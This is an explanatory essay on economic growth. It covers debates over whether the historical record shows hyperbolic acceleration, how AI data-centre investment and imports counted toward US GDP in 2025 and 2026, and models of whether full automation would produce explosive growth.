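Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the early data are too weak to show steady acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump in growth fits the data at least as well as steady acceleration does.

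Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 and got a B somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as Kremer's theory implies, but that any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output. Garfinkel accepted this, but his range for B includes zero, so the early data are still consistent with no acceleration.

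The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended steady acceleration by extrapolating population growth backwards. If the population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700 and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown 13,000-fold by 1 CE. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have sped up. Christiano conceded that the argument depends on the population figure for 1 CE. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe.

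The remaining disagreement is largely about which story was more plausible to begin with. Christiano prefers one simple process with noise, because a series of separate modes has more parameters and can fit almost anything. Garfinkel thinks that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ too much for one equation to describe them all. For instance, nomadic people couldn't accumulate much capital, and farmers got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Christiano answered that if many such factors changed independently, their combined effect would be gradual. Garfinkel thinks the changes were linked. In one account he cites, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal together made it worth inventing labour-saving machines.

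Archaeology offers some support for separate jumps. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* attributes the start of farming mainly to climate change at the end of the last ice age. If that is right, Kremer's loop didn't cause the first big acceleration, though it may have operated afterwards. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still considers steady acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Errors in the population figures make a stronger claim for either side hard to justify.

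### The missing acceleration

Data from the last century are far better, and they fit the hyperbola badly. The table compares the growth rate that Roodman's fitted equation gives for a particular year, excluding random shocks, with the growth that followed.

| Year | Fitted equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% (to 1000) |
| 1500 | 0.32% | 0.19% (to 1700) |
| 1820 | 0.56% | 0.84% (to 1870) |
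| 1870 | 0.71% | 2.1% (to 1913) |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% (to 1970) |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.7% (to 2019) |

The equation fits the large rise in growth over two thousand years, but not the speed of the Industrial Revolution or the levelling off that followed. For 2019 it gives growth of about 7 percent a year, nearly twice the actual rate, so its date of 2047 for infinite output is too early even if growth is hyperbolic. If we start from the actual rate of 3.7 percent and keep B at 0.55, output becomes infinite around 2069.

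Roodman acknowledges the misfit but thinks steady growth is harder to explain. In models where output feeds back into population, capital and technology, growth almost never settles at a constant rate. In Jones's theory, population growth could keep the growth rate constant in the long run, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. The last century could therefore be a temporary departure from the trend.

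This is possible, but the fall in fertility gives a specific reason why acceleration stopped. The hyperbola assumes that more output leads to more people who have ideas, and for now it doesn't. Acceleration would probably return only if something restored that link. AI might do so if it could replace researchers, because a richer economy could then build more AI researchers. Whether growth would then explode depends on the growth model.

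### What the long record can say about AI

The long record shows that growth rates can change by large factors. World output grew about 20 times as fast in 1950–2000 as in 1500–1700. Explosive growth, which usually means about 30 percent a year, would be only eight times today's rate. So growth won't necessarily stay as steady as it has been since 1870, but there have been at most two or three such accelerations to learn from. Rejecting the hyperbola doesn't rule out another acceleration, and Garfinkel himself thinks that two past jumps would make a third more likely than not.

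The series also measures different things in different periods. Before 1500, growth in output mostly meant more people eating about as much as before. Between 1950 and 2019, population tripled and income per person rose more than fourfold, with much of it spent on goods that hadn't existed earlier. Asterisk's *GDP* notes that by Maddison's estimates Roman Italy was slightly richer than Malawi is today, though Malawians have vaccines and phones. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the history blog Book and Sword, calls world GDP per person the wrong measure for the ancient world. AI could transform the economy without any population growth, so a series that mostly tracked population for nine tenths of its length is a weak guide to when that might happen.

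The two readings also differ on how much warning GDP would give. On Roodman's curve, growth passes 15 percent a year about 12 years before the explosion and 30 percent about 6 years before, so people would see it coming. In Hanson's model, a new mode can grow inside the old economy for a long time before it is big enough to notice. In his example, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes visible in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its usual level in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041, for instance from 3.7 to 3.9 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

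Christiano's guess for AI lies between these. If the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it will add about 5 percentage points to growth once it makes up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later.

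## AI investment and imports in US GDP in 2025 and 2026

The kind of acceleration Roodman and Hanson describe would have to come from what AI produces, but the debate over AI and US growth in 2025 and 2026 was mostly about what companies spent to build it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), five US technology companies planned to spend $700 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other big projects, about as much as Sweden's economy produces in a year. Economists' estimates of the share of 2025 US growth that came from AI spending ranged from zero to 92 percent, mainly because the economists treated imports differently.

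### A data centre in the accounts

Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centres in the US, including $75 billion on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $75 billion, so GDP rises by $25 billion. The $25 billion is what people and firms in the US produced, such as the work of builders and electricians. The table compares this with two other cases, in billions of dollars.

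| | Fixed investment | Inventories | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported equipment, installed | +100 | 0 | +75 | +25 |
| Imported equipment, still in a warehouse | +25 | +75 | +75 | +25 |
| American-made equipment, installed | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 |

Three quarters is a realistic share for equipment in the cost of a data centre. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a modern data centre costs about $4.5 million for each rack of servers. The rack costs $3 million, electrical systems $530,000, cooling $380,000 and the building $240,000. Land costs another $120,000, which doesn't count towards GDP because land is not produced.

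Part of the price of an imported server pays for American work. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but other companies make most of them in Asia. If a $3 million server includes $1 million for Nvidia's design, the GDP accounts should subtract the full $3 million as an import and add $1 million as an export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may omit some of these exports, which would understate AI's contribution to GDP.

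### Why imports don't lower GDP

Subtracting an imported server only cancels spending already counted in investment, as with the foreign car in BEA's example. Many reports nevertheless treat the subtraction as a loss. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cited an estimate that imports of AI equipment "took" about 1.5 percentage points from US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. But if companies hadn't imported that equipment, investment and inventories would have contributed about 1.5 points less, and growth would have been the same. Carpinelli and colleagues also call imports "a drag", though their calculations treat them correctly.

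NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025) describes this correctly, and BEA is also careful. BEA's summary for the third quarter of 2026 says that falling exports partly offset growth, but it mentions imports in a separate sentence, as a subtraction in the calculation.

Imports can lower GDP indirectly if they replace things that Americans would otherwise have made. This probably matters little for AI servers so far, because the US has few factories that could make them.

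### Who said 92 percent, 39 percent and zero

The 92 percent figure comes from a September 2025 post on X by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. As Carpinelli and colleagues report it, information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025.

Their data show roughly where such a number comes from. The two categories make up about 4 percent of GDP and grew at annual rates of 36 percent in the first quarter and 20 percent in the second. Multiplying growth by share gives contributions of about 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points, or 1.1 on average. GDP growth was −0.6 and 3.8 percent, or 1.6 on average, so the two categories account for about 70 percent of it. The research firm Evercore ISI also got 70 percent before subtracting imports. Furman's figure would require total growth of about 1.2 percent or a slightly larger contribution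 from AI, but he clearly did not subtract imports.

A share like this can change a lot even if AI spending doesn't. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that BEA has since revised growth in those quarters to 0.1 and 4 percent. If the two categories still contributed 1.1 points, their share would now be about 54 percent.

Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and a co-author calculated the 39 percent figure. It covers the first nine months of 2025 and includes spending on software, computers and research. Rubinton told The Spokesman-Review that it is probably the maximum, because not all of this spending was on AI. 余 summarises a similar calculation by the financial weekly Barron's in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. Barron's also counted communications equipment and data-centre buildings, and got 37 percent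 for the nine months but only 14 percent for the third quarter.

These two figures also appear to include imports. With imports included, equipment and software alone contributed about a third of growth over the nine months, and the extra categories could plausibly account for the rest.

Other economists subtracted imports. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from investment in equipment and software and got contributions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the first three quarters. They put this at around 20 percent of growth, though their rounded quarterly figures come to about 15 percent. Joseph Politano, who writes a newsletter on the US economy, estimated that AI contributed 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in 2025. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs said AI investment had made "basically zero" difference that year.

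| Estimate | Period in 2025 | What it counts | Imports subtracted | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half | Information processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| Rubinton | First nine months | Software, computers, research | Apparently not | 39% |
| Barron's | First nine months | As Rubinton, plus communications equipment and data-centre buildings | Apparently not | 37% |
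| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months | Information processing equipment, software | Yes | About 20% |
| Politano | Full year | AI-related spending | Yes | 9% |
| Goldman Sachs | Full year | AI investment | Yes | About zero |

A rough calculation suggests that the low estimates are about right for data centres. Large technology companies invested $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. At that pace, spending for 2025 would be about $370 billion, or $125 billion more than the year before. If a quarter of the increase paid for American production, it added about $30 billion, or 0.1 percent, to a GDP of $31 trillion. This leaves out smaller companies and most software, but it also treats data centres built abroad as if they were in the US.

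### Which figure to use

The figures that include imports measure how much of the increase in spending went on computers and software, wherever they came from. Subtracting imports shows how much American production the spending paid for, which is what matters for GDP.

Subtracting imports from AI investment but not from other spending is misleading. Carpinelli and colleagues note that consumers contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, and conclude that AI had not replaced them as its main source. But consumers also buy imports. Rubinton gives the example of a shop that pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000. Consumption rises by $1,000, but GDP rises by only about $500. A fair comparison would subtract imported consumer goods as well as imported AI equipment. Consumers would probably still have contributed more than AI over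 the nine months, because they spend so much on American services, but the gap would be smaller.

It is also hard to know which imports to subtract. In the first quarter of 2025, imports of computers and related goods grew at an annual rate of 236 percent, while investment in computers grew at 104 percent. Businesses were stocking up before new tariffs took effect, so some of the imported machines must have gone into inventories. Subtracting these imports from AI investment without adding the increase in inventories understates AI's contribution to GDP growth in that quarter, and may overstate it later, when companies install the machines.

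Economists can avoid the problem by summing each industry's value added instead. Carpinelli and colleagues did this for computer manufacturing, data processing and internet services, and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth in the first two quarters of 2025, or about 40 percent of it. This is higher than their estimate from investment because it includes the services that technology firms sell. However, about half of the contribution came from computer systems design, which includes much ordinary programming.

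BEA can't settle the dispute because it has no separate category for AI. Even its most detailed tables group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how BEA could produce a satellite account for AI. BEA would have to define AI, find the product categories that contain it, and estimate AI's share of each.

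The last step is the hardest because chip makers' financial reports don't always separate American production from foreign production, and a government survey that included a question about companies' AI research in 2019 hasn't repeated it consistently. In their earlier paper, Highfill and colleagues suggest using the wages of data scientists and similar workers as a possible upper limit on AI software production. Whether data-centre construction belongs in the account would also need discussion. They expect that changing the official surveys to identify AI would take many years.

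### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's quarterly growth rates are annualised, so they show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. In its advance estimate of 29 October 2026, BEA put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. On 25 November it raised this to 4.3 percent, as reported in The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Before annualising, the revised growth over the quarter was about 1.1 percent.

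BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate)* (2025) also gave 4.3 percent, so the third quarter of 2025 is easy to confuse with this one. In January 2026, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) raised that figure to 4.4 percent. The table shows how much the estimates for recent quarters have changed. Most of these estimates come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), which collects its release summaries, and the last figure for late 2025 comes from Brown's chart.

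| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| First, 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6%, 2.1%, 2.5% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5%, 2.2% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

In four of the five quarters, at least one revision was as large as most estimates of AI's contribution after subtracting imports.

Investment in AI equipment boomed in the third quarter of 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent in the advance estimate. In the revised estimate, investment in all business equipment grew at 21.8 percent.

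*美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) breaks down the revised figures for US third-quarter GDP. Equipment contributed 8.2 percentage points and software about 3.4 to the 16.1 percent growth in business investment. If business investment is about 14 percent of GDP, equipment added roughly 1.1 points to GDP growth and software 0.5. Imports subtracted about 2.6 points. These figures are approximate because the article's components of business investment add up to 15.2 points instead of 16.1.

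Subtracting the 1.5 points of AI equipment imports that Kommersant reports would leave only about 0.1 points of GDP growth from equipment and software together. This is probably too low, because some of the imported chips and servers may have gone into inventories. Consumer spending and private fixed investment, which make up roughly 86 percent of GDP, together grew at a rate of 5.8 percent, so they contributed about 5 points. Falling exports and rising imports together subtracted 3.2 points. For GDP to grow by 4.3 percent, inventories and government spending must have contributed about 2.5 points, and much of this was probably inventories.

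### Computer prices and real investment

Brown attributes the upward revision partly to stronger software investment. But according to Prokerala's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), BEA said the software revision mainly reflected new producer price data. The earlier price index for software was too high, so part of the revision from 3.4 to 4.3 percent came from a better deflator, not from companies spending more on software than BEA had thought.

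The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. BEA's summary of the quarter gives no price for computers, so it does not confirm this figure. A rise would not be surprising, though, since Highfill and colleagues had already cited evidence that demand for AI had greatly increased chip and server prices.

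If spending on computers rises at an annual rate of 50 percent and prices rise at 13.1 percent, real investment grows by 1.5 / 1.131 − 1, or about 33 percent. If prices had instead fallen by 5 percent, as buyers of computers used to expect, the same spending would give real growth of 58 percent. When prices rise, companies get less computing power for each dollar, so part of the growth in AI spending does not count as growth in real GDP.

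The price index for investment may also miss improvements in computers. For imported computers, this doesn't change real GDP if the import price index has the same error, because real investment and real imports are then too low by the same amount.

### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre raises GDP even if the centre never runs a useful program. The wages of the builders and electricians count in full. Using AI raises GDP only if it makes people and firms more productive, so that they produce more with the labour and equipment they have. Rapid growth in data-centre investment therefore shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but it provides very little evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

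Carpinelli and colleagues think the services sold by a finished data centre could soon contribute about as much to GDP as the investment in it did. In October 2025, renting a rack of AI servers for a year cost between $6.6 million and $10.1 million. Running the rack cost about $0.2 million a year, so a fully used one could earn back its $4.5 million cost within about a year, even allowing for discounts and other expenses. They also assume that customers buy a large share of the services for final use. This seems optimistic, because companies buy a good deal of AI as an intermediate input.

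Revenue from AI services isn't always evidence that anyone outside the AI industry finds them useful. If OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a new model, the national accounts can count the cost as investment in research, which raises GDP whether or not the model turns out to be any good. Measuring how much AI use contributes to GDP would require separating these sales from sales to households and foreign customers, and no public data do this.

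### Crowding out and stock-market wealth

All the estimates for 2025 leave out what would have happened without AI investment. The electricians who wire data centres might otherwise have worked on offices or houses. If $10 billion of the $25 billion of domestic work in the first example replaced other construction, the data centres raised GDP by only $15 billion.

The National Memo argues that AI investment is already crowding out a substantial amount of other investment. Businesses in several parts of the US can't find construction workers, investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and real spending on other equipment has barely grown in two years. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. AI companies also borrow heavily, which may have raised interest rates for other borrowers. But deportations have also reduced the supply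 of construction workers, and The National Memo says AI probably doesn't explain most of the one-point rise in long-term interest rates over the past year. It is therefore hard to say how much other investment would have grown without AI.

Stock-market gains work in the opposite direction by raising consumer spending. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026, although total real wages had risen by only 0.6 percent over the past year. The National Memo suggests that richer households are spending some of their stock-market gains. If optimism about AI added $5 trillion to the value of Americans' shares, and they spent 3 cents of every extra dollar, spending would rise by $150 billion, or about 0.5 percent of GDP, before subtracting imports. This is several times the rough estimate above for data centres in 2025, and an economist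 who looks only at investment would miss it. Like construction, this spending depends on what investors expect from AI rather than on what AI can do now.

### What a fall in AI investment would mean

Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. If companies spend $700 billion on data centres in 2026 and the same amount in 2027, the second year's spending supports just as many jobs but adds nothing to growth. If spending then falls, the decline lowers growth.

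A fall in AI investment would directly reduce GDP by less than the fall itself, because imports would fall too. If companies cut spending on US data centres by $200 billion, and three quarters of this would have gone on imported equipment, GDP would fall by $50 billion, or about 0.16 percent. If the boom added almost nothing to growth, the direct damage from a bust should be about as small. A crash in AI shares could do more harm by making households spend less. On the other hand, if AI investment has crowded out much other investment, some builders and lenders would move to other projects.

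A fall in investment would be weak evidence about AI capability. Companies might invest less because interest rates have risen, investors have become less willing to fund them, computers have become more expensive, or better software lets them do more with the computers they have. None of these would make existing models worse. Growth in technology investment slowed from 36 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 5 percent in the third, but that is little reason to think AI systems had stopped improving.

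Rental prices would help to show why investment was falling. If data centres were still full and rents held up, the likely cause would be a lack of money or equipment. If rents fell and servers were idle, customers probably wanted less AI than companies had expected, at least at its current price and quality. Weak demand would be a bad sign for AI's usefulness to businesses, but a model could still do well on tests that few customers care about. A long slump could eventually slow progress in capability, because AI companies need large amounts of computing to train new models and their servers quickly become outdated.

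## Whether full automation would have to speed up GDP growth

The dispute over AI investment was mostly about a percentage point of growth or less. People who expect explosive growth are thinking of a different situation, in which AI and robots can do all the work that people do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for and against it. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is more than 30 percent above its previous record, a definition that excludes recovery from a crash. The basic argument has four premises:

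1. Machines can do every task that people do, including building more machines.
2. Twice as many machines therefore produce twice as much.
3. People invest part of the output in new machines, so machines and output grow together.
4. Better technology lets each machine produce more, which raises the growth rate itself.

### Robots that build robots

The second premise is false today. If capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling all equipment without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. The next doubling costs twice as much and adds another 32 percent, so investment alone can't keep growth high.

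If machines need no workers, this limit disappears and the model becomes very simple:

Y = A × K

growth = s × A − d

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) uses robots to explain how full automation could affect GDP growth. Y is output, K is the number of robots, and A is the number of robots each robot could build in a year. People invest a share s of output, and a share d of the robots wears out each year.

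If 1,000 robots could each build half a robot a year, their combined yearly output would be equivalent to 500 robots. Investing a fifth of this would add 100 robots, while 50 old ones would wear out. The number of robots, and with it output, would grow by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent, every year. If technology improved until each robot could build one robot a year, growth would rise to 15 percent. At two robots a year, it would reach 35 percent.

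Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth in this model. If each robot could build only 0.3 robots a year, the same economy would grow by 1 percent. Explosive growth also requires machines that are cheap compared with what they produce. Trammell thinks they could become extremely cheap. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year given enough resources, and he sees no reason robots would have to be slower.

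### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth without any improvement in technology. In their model, people can invest in AI workers or in ordinary capital. With US figures, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. To estimate the actual cost, they assume that AI will need as much computing as a human brain, which the researcher Joseph Carlsmith put at very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing also costs about $15,000. Western countries have often saved 20 percent of their income, so explosive growth looks possible.

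The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because $15,000 pays for only one year of computing, while the formula uses the cost of a worker that lasts longer. On Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, an Nvidia H100 chip costs $30,000 and does as much computing as 1.6 brains. An AI worker would therefore cost about $19,000, or $38,000 with three years of electricity, and the saving rate would have to be between 23 and 38 percent.

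Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is ten times as large, which would rule out explosive growth at 2023 prices. But computing prices had been halving about every two and a half years, a rate that cuts them tenfold in a little over eight years. Robots may be a bigger problem. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to save more than 75 percent of their income. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their estimate, though they note that mass production could make them much cheaper.

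### Machines that do research

In the robot example, better technology simply arrives. If machines also do the research, a larger economy can pay for more of it, and growth can feed on itself. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^b, where b is below one if something other than machines is scarce. They also allow for ideas getting harder to find. If r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 percent, growth accelerates when:

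b + r > 1

They take r to be 0.32, from a study of the US economy by Bloom and colleagues. If b is 1 and the number of machines and research spending both double, output rises by a factor of 2 × 2^0.32, or 2.5, which is enough to more than double both again. If b is 0.6, output rises only 1.9-fold and growth slows down. Growth speeds up only if b is above 0.68.

Tom Davidson made a similar argument in 2021. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output led to more ideas, which sped up growth until richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

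An earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2018) reached a more mixed result. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, its model can produce faster growth, or even infinite output in finite time, if AI automates research. But it can also produce limited growth when nearly all tasks are automated, because the few tasks left to people limit total output.

### When automation takes decades

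Erdil and Besiroglu think weak links would still allow an enormous one-off gain. If people are left with a fraction f of all tasks, machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people still do a tenth of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the rest can raise output at most a hundredfold. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit is about 27-fold. These limits are too high if machines can do only a limited amount of work. If AI supplies nine times as much work as people do now, output can rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run no more than 100 million simulated workers.

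A one-off gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly enough. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over 17 years means growth of 30 percent a year, but over 40 years it means only 12 percent. However, weak links push most of the gain towards the end of the period. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 and that machines take over 2.5 percent of today's tasks each year, doing each a hundred times as productively as people.

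| Year | Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Average growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.7 | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 30 | 75% | 9.5 | 11% |
| 40 | 100% | 100 | 27% |

Over the last four years of the 40-year transition, growth averages 38 percent a year. So even automation this slow can end in explosive growth, provided that machines eventually take over everything. If they stop at 75 percent, output rises less than tenfold and growth never comes near 30 percent.

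### Regulation, land and delays

Regulation could prevent full automation. A law that requires a human doctor or judge leaves a weak link in place however capable AI is. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because governments around the world would have to maintain it for decades while AI became cheaper and the gains from allowing it grew. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated the bans. But England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners, which is harder than stopping hospitals at home from replacing their doctors.

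Trammell expects that some jurisdiction will sooner or later let robots do everything. If that jurisdiction produces 1 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, it initially adds only 0.3 percentage points to world growth, so restrictions elsewhere could still delay explosive world growth.

Twice as many machines may not produce twice as much, because land and energy are scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30 percent a year would cover all habitable land after 16 years. That would be long enough to count as explosive growth, but hardly anyone would accept the loss of every farm and forest.

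Scarcity could slow growth long before the land ran out. The size of the effect again depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. If land always earns 10 percent of income, b is 0.9 and growth can still accelerate. If nothing can replace land, its share rises as everything else becomes abundant, and b eventually falls below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that growth sped up about thirtyfold after the invention of farming before slower population growth held it back. By a version of Laplace's rule, this one bottleneck implies a 40 percent chance of another before growth becomes ten times faster. They think the chance that scarcity prevents explosive growth is substantially lower than that. Estimates for today's economies put b well above 0.68, and even if scarce inputs eventually held growth back, the switch from human to AI workers could still make it explosive for some time.

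New machines also take time to build, which weakens the premise about investment. Erdil and Besiroglu report that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. They don't find growth of 30 percent a year far-fetched for an economy where AI helps with construction, since China has sustained about 10 percent and has reached 15 percent. But delays matter more when growth is fast. In the example with growth of 35 percent, two extra years before each new robot could start work would cut growth to about 22 percent. With such a delay, growth could still be explosive only if robots were even cheaper.

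### Slower GDP growth with better machines

These objections all concern how much the economy can produce. Trammell raises a different problem, that people may want new goods once machines can produce far more of the old ones. If robots don't consume anything, a hundredfold rise in output has to go to the same number of people, who won't want a hundred times as much bread.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows with an example that GDP growth can then slow down even though machines do everything. Everyone has the same tastes:

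utility = log(good 1) + good 2

Each extra unit of good 1 is worth less than the last, while every unit of good 2 is worth the same. At first only good 1 exists and its output grows by 2 percent a year, so GDP also grows by 2 percent.

In year 0, when each person gets one unit of good 1, an invention fully automates its production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same, and the next unit of either is worth the same, so nobody buys good 2 yet. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, continuously compounded. People keep buying one unit of good 1 and spend the rest of their income on good 2, because a second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2 at the same price. GDP grows by 30 percent a year, and by year 14 each person can afford about 67 units, one of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

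From then on, productivity in good 1 doubles every year and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time good 1 becomes half as expensive, people buy twice as much of it, and another unit is worth half as much to them. They have no reason to spend more or less on it than before. Good 1 therefore keeps 1/67 of spending, and GDP growth is 100 percent / 67, or about 1.5 percent. (This values each year's growth at the previous year's prices. The Fisher formula gives about 1.1 percent.)

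| Year | Good 1 bought | Good 2 bought | Good 1's share of spending | GDP growth | Utility | Utility without good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2% until now | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 7.2 | 12% | 30% | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 1 | 66 | 1.5% | 30% until now | 66 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 66 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73 | 11 |

The last column shows what would have happened if nobody had invented good 2. GDP would have doubled every year after year 14, and by year 24 it would have been about 900 times higher than in the economy with both goods. Yet everyone is better off with good 2, since they choose to buy some of it even though they could still spend all their money on good 1.

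This example doesn't depend on a measurement error. Good 2 enters at a price where demand for it is zero, so GDP misses no consumer surplus when it arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to worries about GDP that statistical offices will probably keep up with AI, but this doesn't answer the example. In their own analysis of consumer demand, they assume tastes for which real GDP exactly follows utility.

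New goods can also raise living standards in a way that more of the old ones can't. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. He thinks a middle-class person there would be worse off than a middle-class American today, however many horses everyone had. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the real example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

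### Riedel's objection

The usual argument from Baumol's cost disease is that growth stays slow because people still have to do some of the work. Critics can reply that full automation, by definition, leaves no such work. This reply fails against Trammell's example, in which machines also make good 2, and growth slows because people spend most of their money on a good whose output has stopped growing.

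Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, agreed with the arithmetic but argued that the result comes from the utility function and has little to do with automation or new goods. In Riedel's version, both goods are available from the start, and productivity always grows faster in good 1. People buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, then spend more and more on good 2, and GDP growth falls towards good 2's slower rate.

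Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year for good 1 and 0.2 percent for good 2, and automation multiplies both rates by ten. While people buy only good 1, GDP grows by 30 percent a year. As they switch to good 2, growth falls towards 2 percent, below the 3 percent before automation. But GDP growth would have slowed without automation too, eventually to 0.2 percent. Riedel concluded that past growth is a reasonable guide to the future unless automation arrives just as people's spending shifts.

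Trammell accepted that his example is basically Baumol's if good 2 was always possible but too expensive. He replied that the timing need not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing work may also create goods that nobody would otherwise have made. Riedel doubted that many products would be impossible to make without full automation, and thought we would learn more from better understanding what people want than from guessing about new products. Trammell added "new goods" to the title of his post.

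Riedel seems right that automation by itself doesn't produce the slowdown. Trammell gets it only by adding a good that absorbs nearly all spending and then stops improving, even though machines can do every kind of research. His example shows that a slowdown is possible, and he says he claims no more than that. He would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and notes that new goods would raise GDP growth further if their output grew faster than average.

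### Every good explodes but GDP doesn't

Trammell also gives an example in which no good ever stops improving. There is an endless series of goods, each giving at most one unit of utility, however much of it people consume. Every good gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, but different goods become free at different times. A good that will become free in i years now costs i. People always have a total budget of ¼, and they buy only goods that will be free within a year.

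The table shows five of these goods at one moment. Spending is relative to the average good that people are paying for.

| Years until free | Price | Quantity bought | Relative spending | Quantity growth per year | Spending × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 272% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
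| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

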